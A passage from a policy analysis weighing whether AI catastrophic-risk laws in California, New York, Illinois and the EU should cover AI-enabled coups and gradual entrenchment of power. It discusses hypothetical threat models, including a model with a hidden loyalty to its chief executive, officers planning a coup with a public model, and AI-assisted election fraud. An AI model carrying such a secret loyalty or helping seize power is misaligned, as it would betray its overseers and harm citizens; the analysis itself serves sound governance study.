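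Deciding who should receive the information is also difficult. An assessment that goes only to the chief executive is useless if the chief executive is the plotter, so Forethought wants employees and outsiders to see it. But giving it to the government creates another danger. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that officials could use the access they need for testing a model to influence its behaviour. One commenter on Forethought's report imagined leaders citing the risk of coups to justify putting their own allies in charge of AI companies. These concerns are a reason to send the assessments to several institutions that don't answer to the same person.

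### Do companies assess what the law names?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and concentrated on categories chosen in advance, such as CBRN weapons and cyber offence. The scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, but they suggest that a company is unlikely to analyse coups unless something puts them on its list of risks.

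It is less clear that the law decides which risks companies list. Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily, before the Code or California's law existed, and were already concerned with weapons and cyber-attacks, so legislators may have copied the companies' categories. Stelling and colleagues compared some frameworks with earlier versions and found that commitments had sometimes weakened without clear justification, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either law.

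Harmful manipulation would be a better test of whether companies follow legal categories, because the Code requires signatories to assess it and the state laws do not list it. If signatories added it to their frameworks after July 2025 and other companies did not, the Code is probably the reason. So far, the evidence is indirect, such as OpenAI's decision to match its governance framework to the state laws.

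If the law named seizure of power as a risk, companies would also have to cover coups in their frameworks for catastrophic risks, whether or not they wanted to. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), auditors in Illinois will check whether companies comply with their own frameworks, so if a framework leaves coups out, the auditors will have nothing on coups to check.

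But an auditor could find full compliance with a weak framework. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and that measures against loss of control were mostly plans for further research. Both the Code and the state laws name loss of control as a risk. If a legislature added seizure of power to the list without saying what counts as an adequate safeguard, companies might do little more than add a heading to their frameworks.

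## The view that catastrophic-risk laws should stay confined to measurable physical and financial harm

The opposite view is that a law on catastrophic risk should cover only harm that a court can count in deaths, injuries or dollars. Its supporters may agree that an AI-enabled coup would be a disaster, but they think a statute on AI developers is the wrong law to address it. The arguments for this view come mostly from debates in California and Brussels, where people argued for narrow laws in general, not specifically against covering coups.

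### How California's definition became narrower

California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, covered a broader range of harms than the current law. In June 2024, the bill listed weapons, cyber-attacks, serious crimes by autonomous models, and "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*, 2024). A bloodless coup could plausibly have fallen into the last category.

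Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered only the largest models, ignored the settings in which people used them, and lacked a sound basis in evidence. He did not object to the kinds of harm it listed. He then convened a working group, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines.

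Senator Scott Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on that report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill in *SB 53* (2025), for a July hearing, and in a second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), for a September hearing. The definition changed considerably between the versions.

| Version | Harm required | Crimes by the model | Open-ended category | Who could change which models or developers the law covers |
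|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | Any serious or violent felony, committed autonomously | Other grave harms of comparable severity | A new state agency, by regulation |
| SB 53, early July 2025 | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Extortion, theft, or any serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | None | Attorney general, by regulation |
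| SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight | None | Legislature, advised by the state technology department |

The lower casualty threshold widened the definition, but the list of crimes became shorter. In September the Assembly committee said that most of the changes since July were meant to "address opposition concerns". It defended the final list by arguing that each item had required expert knowledge before frontier models existed.

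By that standard, the officers' coup is a weak candidate for the list, since officers have long staged coups without AI. The chief executive's model is a stronger candidate because AI would replace human supporters. A focus on marginal risk would therefore exclude some coups from the law, but not all.

In both analyses of SB 53, the committee quoted a warning from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, that people in control of powerful AI systems may use them to suppress dissent. The committee didn't explain why the definition leaves this danger out. The record shows that legislators wanted a short list, but not that they considered including coups and decided against it.

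New York's adoption of nearly the same definition in March 2026 adds little support for this view. The Assembly committee had already noted in September 2025 that the two states' bills defined the risks similarly, and New York may have wanted the same rules as California.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter also wanted narrow obligations, limited to risks specific to frontier capabilities. Their statement at the start of the chapter shows that they were worried about how many companies would be affected. They expected hundreds of models to exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years. Their chapter gives power concentration as an example, so they should not be counted as opponents of covering it.

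### Knowing in advance what to assess

Trade associations have pressed hardest for definitions that companies can apply without guesswork. In July 2025 the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained to the Assembly committee that the definition of catastrophic risk left room for "subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators". In September the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and two technology associations asked for a "brightline threshold" for which dangers employees may report, according to the committee's second analysis. Neither objection was about seizures of power, but the concern behind both applies more strongly to them.

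Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons can focus on particular steps in making a pathogen. To test whether it can help with a seizure of power, a company would have to examine political work such as organising a march, drafting an emergency decree or finding out which officials are loyal. People nearly always do these things for lawful purposes. Two companies could study the same model in good faith and disagree about whether it posed the risk.

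CalChamber's coalition also told the Assembly committee in July that the bill was vastly expanded by counting harm from a "scheme or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident. The final law counts only harm from a single incident. This gives developers a more definite event to plan for, but it makes a slow entrenchment of power very hard to fit into the definition.

Developers can also rely on the list staying the same until the legislature amends it. Each year, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update the definitions of covered models and developers, but the September bill did not require this for the definition of catastrophic risk.

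Still, the existing definition is less precise than this argument suggests. A risk must be "foreseeable and material", the model must "materially contribute" to the harm, and for the listed crimes it must act without "meaningful" human oversight. These terms all require judgement. A developer can't test directly for the specified deaths and damage either, and has to estimate whether its model could lead to them. California lets companies set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and it could do the same for a model's ability to help with a coup.

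The figures are more useful after the event, when investigators can count the dead and value the damage but might never agree on whether a change of government was a seizure of power.

### Disputes about legitimacy

A seizure of power is illegitimate by definition, but the two sides usually dispute who is legitimate. An incumbent who stays in office after a close election will claim to have won, and may accuse protesters of attempting a coup. If the law requires developers to prevent their models from helping with seizures of power, somebody has to decide which side is acting illegitimately.

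That person may have a stake in the answer. The attorneys general who enforce the laws of California, New York and Illinois are elected politicians. Suppose one of them investigates a developer because an opposition movement used its model to organise strikes against the governor. Even if the state had no chance of winning in court, the company could train its model to refuse all such requests to avoid the trouble. The opposition would then lose a tool while the government kept its own, and a rule against coups would have helped an incumbent to entrench himself.

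The trade associations did not make this argument in the letters that the Assembly committee quoted. CalChamber's coalition came closest in July 2025, when it opposed giving the attorney general "unfettered" authority to decide which developers the law covers. The concerns that the committee reported were the attorney general's lack of expertise and the legislature's control over major policy, not political reprisals. The legislature later removed the power. A category based on political legitimacy might also face constitutional challenges over vagueness or free speech, whatever the regulator's motives.

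The seriousness of the danger depends on the regulator's powers. According to the Assembly committee, SB 53 doesn't prescribe particular standards for what companies disclose. The attorney general can seek penalties when a company fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. If seizure of power were added to the list, the attorney general could insist that a company address it, but would have no general authority to dictate the conclusion or ban a model. A hostile attorney general could still accuse the company of misleading the public about the risk, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The European Commission could do much more harm with a vague category because it can restrict or withdraw models.

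A legislature could also give the decision to a body with several members. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have created a five-member board to oversee the new agency, with seats for academia, industry and the open-source community. The Assembly committee hoped this mix would keep the agency's work fair and unbiased. But the governor would have appointed three of the five members, subject to Senate confirmation, so such a board would offer limited protection against a governor trying to stay in power unlawfully.

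Another remedy is to define the risk by events that are easier to establish, such as closing a legislature by force or cancelling a scheduled election. This would work well for the officers' coup, because few people outside the junta would dispute what had happened. It would not work for the slow entrenchment, because each step has a plausible legal basis. In that case, the danger of partisan enforcement is a good reason not to give a regulator authority over the category.

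### Existing criminal law

Treason, insurrection and election fraud are already crimes, so one could reasonably ask why developers should also have duties concerning them. CalChamber made a similar argument about misuse in general when it opposed SB 1047, telling the Assembly committee that "liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm" because a developer cannot foresee or block every harmful use of its model. CalChamber was discussing a requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, and it did not mention political crimes.

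The argument has some appeal when applied to coups. A criminal court is a safer place than a regulator's office to judge political conduct, because it would have to find that the officers on trial intended to overthrow the government and would give them a chance to defend themselves. The police can also act before a coup begins, because conspiring to overthrow the government is itself a crime.

However, the police can stop a conspiracy only if they discover it. Plotters ordinarily have to recruit many people, any of whom might inform on them. If AI replaced those recruits, fewer people could inform. If the plotters win, they will control the police and prosecutors and can grant themselves an amnesty. In a self-coup, the incumbent may control them from the start. Risk management can work much earlier, because a developer that audits its model for secret loyalties might find one years before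 anybody tries to use it.

The argument would also count against including the risks already on the list. Murder, theft and attacks with biological weapons are crimes too, yet the state laws require developers to assess whether their models could contribute to them. Legislators evidently thought punishment was not enough when the harm could be very large. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1047 quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harm. The warning was about frontier AI in general, but it is especially relevant to coups, because the people who seized power would also control any later legislation.

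A law can impose duties on developers without making them liable for what the plotters do. SB 53 penalises a company only for its own failures, which largely addresses CalChamber's concern about blaming developers for their users' intentions.

### Procurement, legislative control and competition law

CalChamber also complained to the Assembly committee that SB 1047 regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". Newsom similarly wrote in his veto message that the bill did not consider whether a system was making critical decisions or operating in a high-risk setting. Neither was discussing coups, but the reasoning extends to them. If the danger comes from armies and ministries that run on AI, it may be better to regulate how governments buy and use it.

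Procurement rules could require military AI to refuse unlawful orders and to keep records that its commanders can't delete. Legislatures could decide which government functions AI may take over, for example by requiring congressional consent. Such rules suit cases where an AI obeys whoever commands it, because the developer may see little of what happens after delivery. They would also spare companies from judging whether their own government was legitimate.

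Competition law might reduce the danger of one executive having exclusive access to far better AI than everyone else has. If authorities blocked mergers between leading developers, or exclusive deals for computing power, several companies might stay near the frontier. The Assembly committee connected this danger to market concentration by placing Hendrycks's warning directly after a passage on the dominance of a few large technology companies.

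Regulating developers could even increase that dominance. The Chamber of Progress told the Assembly committee in 2024 that SB 1047 would "entrench the largest incumbent players" by favouring their existing models. This objection is weaker against SB 53, which places its heaviest duties on the largest companies.

All of these alternatives have gaps. A head of government who wants obedient machines may be able to waive the procurement rules or ignore the legislature. A company that gains a lead through its own research may not have broken any competition law. In the officers' coup, the plotters use a publicly available model, so rules on government purchases and market power would make little difference. The chief executive's company would have no duty to check its systems for a secret loyalty before selling them to the armed forces, unless the contract required an audit.

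Governments can use these tools and still impose a duty on developers, as Forethought recommends, so the argument for other instruments is mainly about priorities. It is strongest when the concern is an AI system that complies with government orders. In that case, a rule on how the government uses AI would probably achieve more than adding another risk to the developer's list.

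## The view that gradual entrenchment matters more than a sudden coup

On this view, gradual entrenchment is more dangerous than a coup because no single event marks it. A law can define a coup by events that are easy to establish, such as soldiers closing a legislature. Gradual entrenchment gives people no clear moment at which to resist, and a law based on incidents would not cover it. A legislature could therefore add coups to its list of catastrophic risks and still omit the way a democracy is more likely to end. The works behind this view give better evidence that slow change is dangerous than that it is worse than a coup.

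### Power concentration without a coup

Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for extreme power concentration (acquisition of power, disempowerment of a majority, and entrenchment), and none of them requires a coup.

An actor can acquire superior AI instantly, for example by hacking the most advanced systems, or gradually, as when one company or country slowly builds a lead. An actor can also combine ordinary AI with an advantage it already has. Stead and Hobbs give the example of a government that adds AI to its security apparatus to repress its citizens. The incumbent in the slow entrenchment scenario does much the same, so it doesn't need better AI than everyone else.

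Disempowerment can be political, economic, military or epistemic (control over what people know and believe). Stead and Hobbs list both democratic backsliding and coups as political forms of disempowerment.

They describe five ways the new order could become entrenched. A ruler with loyal AI may no longer need the generals and senior officials who could once have removed him. Ordinary people may lose the leverage they had as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. A lead in AI may keep growing until no rival can challenge it. Values built into AI systems may outlast the people who chose them. Finally, a society may come to depend on AI systems so heavily that it cannot switch them off. The first two matter most to gradual entrenchment.

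That case still might not count as extreme. The definition requires an order that nobody can meaningfully contest, and a general strike or a split in the ruling party could still bring down an incumbent who can't lose an election. Stead and Hobbs also write of "global disempowerment", and capturing one country would not amount to that.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper from a leading machine-learning conference, that people could lose control of their own institutions without a sudden takeover. They call this gradual disempowerment. They reason that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human participation. A government that depends on citizens for taxes, soldiers and civil servants has to keep them reasonably content. As AI replaces human labour and thought, that dependence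 weakens, and formal controls such as voting weaken with it.

Losses of human influence in one area speed up losses in another. If most income flows to the owners of AI, for instance, they can spend more on influencing politics, and the resulting laws may favour them further. According to the longer version of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), this could happen without any single transformative advance in AI.

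The argument supports only part of the case for covering the slow entrenchment. It explains why citizens might lose the power to resist, but it doesn't require a usurper, since control could pass to AI-run institutions instead of a ruler. The slow entrenchment is easier for a law to address because one person directs it, benefits from it and is responsible for it.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) explains why a law that examines one model at a time could miss such a process. The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the breakdown of a whole system rather than the failure of one part. A bank can look sound by itself and still bring down others through its connections to them. Hacker and colleagues therefore think systemic risk should not be defined by the capabilities of single models.

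One proposal for defining systemic risk uses four criteria: the scale of the harm, whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of individual harms, whether it is irreversible, and whether complex connections let it spread. It also distinguishes four levels at which the risk can arise, from a single widely used model to AI built into institutions such as the police. Its examples are discrimination, false information and environmental damage, but the criteria also fit gradual entrenchment well. An unfair tax audit harms one business, but a thousand audits aimed at the opposition's donors can leave the opposition unable to fight an election, which harms every voter.

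### The slow entrenchment under the American laws

The definition of catastrophic risk in *California SB 53* (2025) covers only deaths, injuries or property damage "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model". Gradual entrenchment consists of thousands of small acts over several years. If selective enforcement ruined so many opposition businesses that their losses passed $1 billion, those losses would probably not count together, because they would come from many separate decisions.

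A lawyer could reply that installing the enforcement system was one incident from which all the losses followed. But this stretches the ordinary meaning of "incident". An earlier version of the bill included the words "scheme or course of conduct", which would have supported the argument, but the legislature dropped them. The model would also have to do one of the things the statute lists.

California's regular reports on internal use don't help here. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), developers must submit them every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. But the reports cover only risks that meet the definition, including its limit to a single incident. They also concern the developer's use of its own models, and in this case the user is a government.

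New York's definition is almost identical, so the result should be the same. Illinois's yearly audit will miss entrenchment whenever a company's own framework leaves it out.

### The slow entrenchment under the Code

The Code is more likely to cover gradual entrenchment, because signatories must consider "concentration of power", which isn't limited to sudden events. They decide whether a risk is systemic by looking at its essential characteristics, which come from the Act, and at six contributing characteristics that the European Commission lists in an appendix.

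Several of the six factors closely describe slow entrenchment. A risk weighs more heavily if it grows with the model's reach, sets off chain reactions, lets a few actors do disproportionate harm, or causes changes that take extraordinary effort or time to undo. Removing an incumbent who controls the electoral commission, for example, would take that kind of effort or time.

The same list includes high velocity, which gradual entrenchment lacks. A company could cite this as a reason to treat entrenchment as less serious than a cyber-attack. But the Code's stated reason for considering speed is that a fast-moving risk can outpace mitigations, and a slow change that nobody notices can do so too. The characteristics only inform the company's judgement, so slowness doesn't rule a risk out.

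If a signatory did find the risk systemic, it would have to keep monitoring that risk after release. The Code suggests methods such as talking to affected groups, searching public forums for patterns of use, and analysing usage records in ways that protect privacy. A signatory must also update its Model Report if a change in how people use the model seriously undermines its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. It might well have to do so if a country's tax authority and police adopted the model.

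These rules are poorly suited to slow harm in two ways. Signatories must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but not if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what its setting allows it to do) have stayed the same. An incumbent can extend his control with an unchanged model, and the company would then have to recognise for itself that the change in use was important. Monitoring also ends when the company withdraws the model from the market. An incumbent who needs five years to entrench himself may use several generations of models, and no single model's record would cover the whole period.

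### The comparison with the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires some companies to look for political harm without waiting for an incident. Under Article 34, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess systemic risks at least once a year. These risks include negative effects on civic discourse and elections.

Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. The DSA doesn't require a risk to be specific to the most advanced technology or to have a significant impact on the EU market. It also applies to services already in use, so a company can examine what its product is doing to public debate instead of predicting it.

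The DSA would cover little of this slow entrenchment. It might apply if the incumbent's supporters flooded a social network with false stories, but tax audits, licensing decisions and police surveillance don't take place on platforms. The act is more useful as a precedent for placing a duty on AI developers.

The DSA is a precedent for the form of the duty more than for its results. Hacker and colleagues compare the laws' definitions but don't examine what the platforms' assessments have found, so their preference for the DSA doesn't show that yearly assessments detect entrenchment. One of their examples gives reason for doubt, because X was already subject to the DSA's assessment duties when its chatbot Grok produced non-consensual intimate images on a large scale. That harm was quick and visible, and a company should find it easier to foresee than the slow loss of fair elections.

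The DSA's critics also doubt that assessors can agree on which risks to look for. According to Hacker and colleagues, some scholars argue that the DSA's list of risks is so open that political pressure and negotiation with the platforms will determine what it means. Others point out that computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists can model the same risk in incompatible ways, and that regulators have no principled way to choose between them. The DSA's recitals give little detailed guidance on elections because member states disagree about what platforms should do about political speech. A duty to assess power concentration would probably run into the same disagreement.

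### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out opposition. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it, so their society slides towards catastrophe while nobody organises against it. He thinks this unlikely, because people respond to a new technology according to what they believe it will do to them, and may mobilise well before those effects occur. The process could then stall, reverse or turn into open conflict.

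If he is right, slowness offers some protection because people have years to react, rather than the single night a coup gives them. He uses historical examples, such as the development of modern weapons, only as illustrations, so they don't show how often resistance succeeds.

The objection is weaker against slow entrenchment by an incumbent, because the incumbent uses AI against the people who would resist. It uses surveillance to identify organisers and selective enforcement to cut off their money. Opposition would be most likely to succeed in the early years, when each step still looks minor and few people see a reason to protest. Jedlička's criticism applies mainly to accounts in which nobody is directing events.

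### Why a developer might be the wrong party to regulate

Even if slow entrenchment is the greater danger, a model's developer may be badly placed to prevent it. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) treat power concentration as a risk that can build up without any single AI system behaving badly, with responsibility spread across many actors. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about gradual loss of control. Because no single agent or event causes it, society would have to manage much of it downstream, while deciding how to integrate AI.

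The incumbent might buy surveillance software built on one company's model, use another company's model for tax enforcement, and download a third model for free. Each developer could say, perhaps truthfully, that the incumbent would have beaten the opposition without its model.

This doesn't excuse every developer. California's definition requires only that a model would "materially contribute" to the harm, so a law can cover a contributor without treating it as the sole cause. A company whose model ran most of a country's political surveillance could hardly call its part trivial, though the objection is much stronger for a company whose model drafted some of the tax letters.

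Ordinary success can also look like entrenchment. Popular governments win several elections in a row and appoint officials who agree with them. Companies with good products come to dominate their markets. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Those figures show that a few companies hold a great deal of economic power, but not that anyone has used it to disempower a majority.

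The entrenchment condition can separate the cases by whether opponents could still win. But this may be unclear until they try, and by then it may be too late. A developer would also be a poor judge of whether opponents could still win a foreign election.

A developer also cannot measure this risk before release. A test can show that a model is good at finding patterns in tax records. Whether this helps to entrench a government depends on who uses the model, for how long, and whether the courts are independent enough to strike down unfair decisions. None of these factors affects the model's test score.

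### Indicators and monitoring of aggregate use

Those who want the definitions to cover slow harm can answer that measurement should continue after a model's release. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes economic, cultural and political indicators of how much influence people still have, though it acknowledges that these lack reference points. Useful measures of slow entrenchment might include the share of tax audits that fall on opposition donors, or the share of licensing decisions that no human official reviews. A single year's figure would prove little, but a steady rise over several years would be a reason to investigate.

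Governments hold most of these figures, and an incumbent with something to hide won't publish them. Courts, election observers and statistical offices could collect some of them for as long as those institutions remained independent. A developer could contribute aggregate usage data, such as how many public bodies in a country rely on its model and for what kinds of task, often without reading individual conversations.

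But the developer can't see how a government uses a downloaded model on its own computers, and government contracts may forbid the developer to keep usage data. Detailed monitoring of political use would also give the company, or any official who could demand its records, a new way to watch the opposition. Requiring developers to report broad categories of government use would be safer than requiring them to look for political wrongdoing.

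### Evidence that would settle whether developers can detect entrenchment

Researchers could use past cases to test whether an AI supplier's records reveal gradual entrenchment early. They would compare governments that used AI while entrenching themselves with governments that used similar tools but later lost an election and left office. Reviewers would see only the records a supplier had at the time, without the country's name or the outcome. If they could identify the entrenching governments from records that predate warnings by courts or election observers, duties on developers would be worthwhile. If they flagged both groups about equally often, the duties would produce false alarms and little warning.

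The same test could show who should hold the duty. If reviewers can succeed only by combining several suppliers' records, a regulator able to combine them would be better placed than any developer, and each company's duty could be limited to passing on its figures.

The AI Office could learn something sooner from the Model Reports it already receives, by checking whether any company has updated a report because governments began to use its model in new ways, and whether the company then reconsidered power concentration. Researchers could also compare what platforms wrote about elections in their yearly DSA assessments with what independent observers later found. If platforms regularly missed problems that outsiders saw, even though they can watch their own services in use, AI developers would be unlikely to do better with less information.

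## Whether a seizure of power meets the EU definition of systemic risk

A company that considers power concentration under the Code need go no further unless the risk meets the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. In the wording of the European Commission's *Article 3*, point 65, such a risk must have three features:

1. It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
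2. It has "a significant impact on the Union market", either through reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act but did not change its definition of systemic risk. Its changes to Article 3 concern only the meaning of "safety component" and the treatment of smaller companies. The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

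A seizure of power clearly threatens public security and fundamental rights. The difficulty lies in the rest of the definition.

### Is the risk specific to the most advanced models?

Under the EU AI Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. People plotting a coup can already get help from weaker models and ordinary software. Whether this excludes coups from the definition depends on the meaning of "specific", which Hacker and colleagues think could be read in three different ways.

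On the narrowest reading, a type of risk is systemic only if weaker models don't pose it at all. Coups, cyber-attacks and disinformation would all fail this test, because older models can help with them. The Code requires every signatory to treat cyber offence as a systemic risk, so its drafters can't have understood the Act this way.

On the broadest reading, the most advanced models only need to have the capability behind the risk, even if weaker models have it too. The officers' coup would then qualify simply because a leading model can write a plan for it. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but they don't think the current text allows this reading. They argue that the Act's use of benchmarks and computing power to identify high-impact capabilities makes little sense if ordinary text generation counts. They add that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose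 models also assume that these capabilities are particular to the most advanced models. The Act's Recital 111 supports their view, since it states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities".

Hacker and colleagues think the prevailing reading lies between these two and compares amounts of risk. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Under this reading, a risk is specific to the most advanced models if it is significantly higher for them than for less advanced ones. Recital 110 of the Act supports this reading because it describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities. Appendix 1.2 of the Code also treats this increase as a reason to consider a risk systemic.

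A company could make the comparison by giving one group of volunteers its newest model and another group an older one, asking both to plan the takeover of an imaginary state, and having experienced officers grade the plans without knowing which model produced them. If the plans were equally good, the new model's help with planning would not be a systemic risk under Hacker and colleagues' reading, however terrible a coup would be. They accept that a risk doesn't count if it is roughly the same in old and new models, even if it is high in absolute terms.

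Planning is only part of a coup. The newest models are likely to differ from older ones much more in how well they do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers than in how well they draft a plan. A company that tested only the quality of a model's advice could therefore miss the part of the risk most likely to meet the EU definition.

The comparison also changes over time. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, calls the test for high-impact capabilities recursive because it compares each model with existing models. Hacker and colleagues point out that a model can lose its systemic status when better ones appear, even though its risks and uses haven't changed. This is a particular problem when assessing the risk of coups. A model that can do the work of a ministry might pose a systemic risk when it is new and few ministries use it, but might no longer have systemic status several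 years later, when many governments have come to depend on it.

### Does it have a significant impact on the Union market?

The narrow reading of "Union market" covers only economic and commercial interests. Hacker and colleagues trace it to the Act's origins in product-safety law and to its legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules for the sake of the internal market. On this reading, a coup that left trade and banking undisturbed might not meet the definition of systemic risk.

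Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading, in which the market is a legal order that rests partly on fundamental rights, so serious damage to those rights also damages the market. The definition gives this reading some support because it refers to a market impact "due to" negative effects on rights and society. The Act also aims to protect fundamental rights and regulates many non-commercial activities. But Hacker and colleagues concede that the wording isn't conclusive, because the definition still seems to require a separate effect on the market.

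Recital 110 also supports the broader reading. It includes negative effects on "democratic processes, public and economic security" among systemic risks and does not mention the market. Anyone who argues that systemic risk requires commercial loss has to explain why the legislators listed democratic processes separately from economic security.

The legal scholar Theodoros Karathanasis also finds two interpretations of the definition, according to *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, the Chair AI Regulation's summary of his 2025 paper. He attributes the confusion to unclear and overlapping terms, such as "high-impact" and "significant impact", which obscure both the source of a risk and how far it must affect the internal market. He assesses the Code's categories partly by whether a risk affects markets, society or both. He worries that providers will exploit the ambiguity,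 for example by conceding that a risk is significant but denying it is systemic.

The choice between the readings may matter less for coups than for discrimination or false information, since a coup will often damage markets too. Companies that trade across borders depend on national courts to enforce contracts and apply EU law. A ruler who controls those courts can confiscate a rival's business or reserve public contracts for supporters. Such effects could reasonably be foreseen even if businesses operated normally right after the coup.

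Under the definition, a risk can also affect the market through reach. The Act doesn't say how much reach is enough for a risk, but its rules for classifying models offer a guide. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) reports that those rules presume a market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to a model. A popular released model would easily pass that figure. A secret model that only a chief executive can use has no reach of this kind, so the argument for covering it must rely on the harm it could do.

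### A coup in one member state or outside the Union

The definition does not require harm in every member state. Recital 110 mentions chain reactions that could affect "up to an entire city", so a risk can be systemic without damaging the whole Union. A coup in one member state would also affect the others, because the new government would claim that state's vote on EU legislation. A company could argue that Article 55 requires it to assess risks "at Union level" and that a coup in a small state is a national matter, but this argument is weak if the new rulers can affect other states' laws and markets.

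A coup outside the Union is harder to fit into the definition. The Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the Union market wherever they are established, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. An American developer can therefore have duties under the Act, but the harm must still affect the Union market. A seizure of power in the United States would almost certainly affect that market because Europe trades so much with the country and relies on its technology, though a coup in a country with few links to Europe probably would not.

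However, the company has to assess the model rather than one particular coup. If a model could help officers capture a capital outside Europe, it might help others capture a European one. The company could exclude the risk more convincingly if it had evidence that the model's help would be decisive only where courts, armies and legislatures were already weak. The danger to the Union might then be too small to be systemic, even if people elsewhere faced a serious threat.

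### Can it spread across the value chain?

A model's value chain consists of the businesses that supply, adapt and use it, such as a software company that builds a product on another company's model. Under *Recital 114* of the AI Act, providers should cooperate with these businesses when managing systemic risks. Hacker and colleagues describe the spread of risk covered by the Act as "vertical", from a model into the services and applications built on it. They contrast it with the "horizontal" spread of harmful material among users, which the Digital Services Act covers.

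Under the narrow reading, the harm itself must spread through products built on the model. For example, a biased model may pass its bias to every recruitment tool built on it. A coup, however, may involve one user and one copy of a model, and its effects spread through the military and government rather than through software suppliers.

The broad reading relies on the words "can be". Under this reading, a risk qualifies if a dangerous capability could spread to many copies and products, where many different plotters could use it. Each coup might involve only one copy, but the risk would exist wherever the model was available.

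The strongest support for the broad reading comes from the risks that everyone accepts as systemic. Recital 110 names biological risks and the Code requires every signatory to assess them, even though a small group with one copy of a model could try to build a biological weapon. Appendix 1.2 also gives weight to harm that a few actors can cause, which would make no sense if a small number of users ruled a risk out.

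Appendix 1.2 of the Code favours the narrow reading. The Act leaves it unclear whether the risk or its effects must be able to spread, but the appendix applies this requirement to "said impact", meaning the impact on the market. It is harder to show that the effects of a coup can spread than that a capability can pass from one product to another. But the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, so this phrase can't add a condition that the Act doesn't contain.

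Carey identifies a related gap in the Act, which defines systemic risk at the level of the model and gives the makers of products built on that model few duties unless their products count as high-risk. A risk is systemic partly because it can spread through such products, but the model's provider remains responsible for managing it and may know little about how a particular product is used.

### The officers, the chief executive and the stolen election

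In the officers' coup, the model is on general release, so its reach and its ability to spread are easy to show, and a junta in a member state would threaten public security and probably the market. It is harder to show that the risk is specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, because the model only advises the officers and an older one might do that nearly as well. A provider that set the risk aside for this reason would have to reconsider if its next model could also coordinate the operation, or do work for which the officers would otherwise have to recruit accomplices.

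The chief executive's model easily meets the specificity requirement, because he depends on capabilities that nobody else has. The effect on the Union market depends on which government he takes over, but it would be large if he took over a member state or the United States. Propagation is the hardest requirement to meet, because the secret model never leaves the company and the loyalty reaches only one customer, the armed forces. But a loyalty that passes from a model into the systems built with it is a clear example of vertical spread, and the company could put the loyalty into civilian products in the same way. Two other provisions could take the case outside the Act, however systemic risk is interpreted. Article 3's definition of general-purpose models excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and the Act separately excludes military uses.

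The stolen election uses AI to break into the computers that count the votes and to write false messages to voters. The break-in probably meets the specificity requirement, since the Code already treats large-scale cyber offence as a systemic risk. The false messages are less certain to meet it because older models can also write them, so the provider would have to find out whether newer models deceive voters much more effectively. Both capabilities can spread to many products.

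The weakest element here is the effect on the market, because a candidate who wins by fraud might leave the courts and the economy alone, at least at first. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that harm to democratic discourse is hard to express in market terms. If the fraud takes place in a member state, the argument that the definition covers it therefore rests mainly on the broader reading of "Union market" and on the recital's reference to democratic processes.

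### The legal weight of recitals, the Code and Commission guidance

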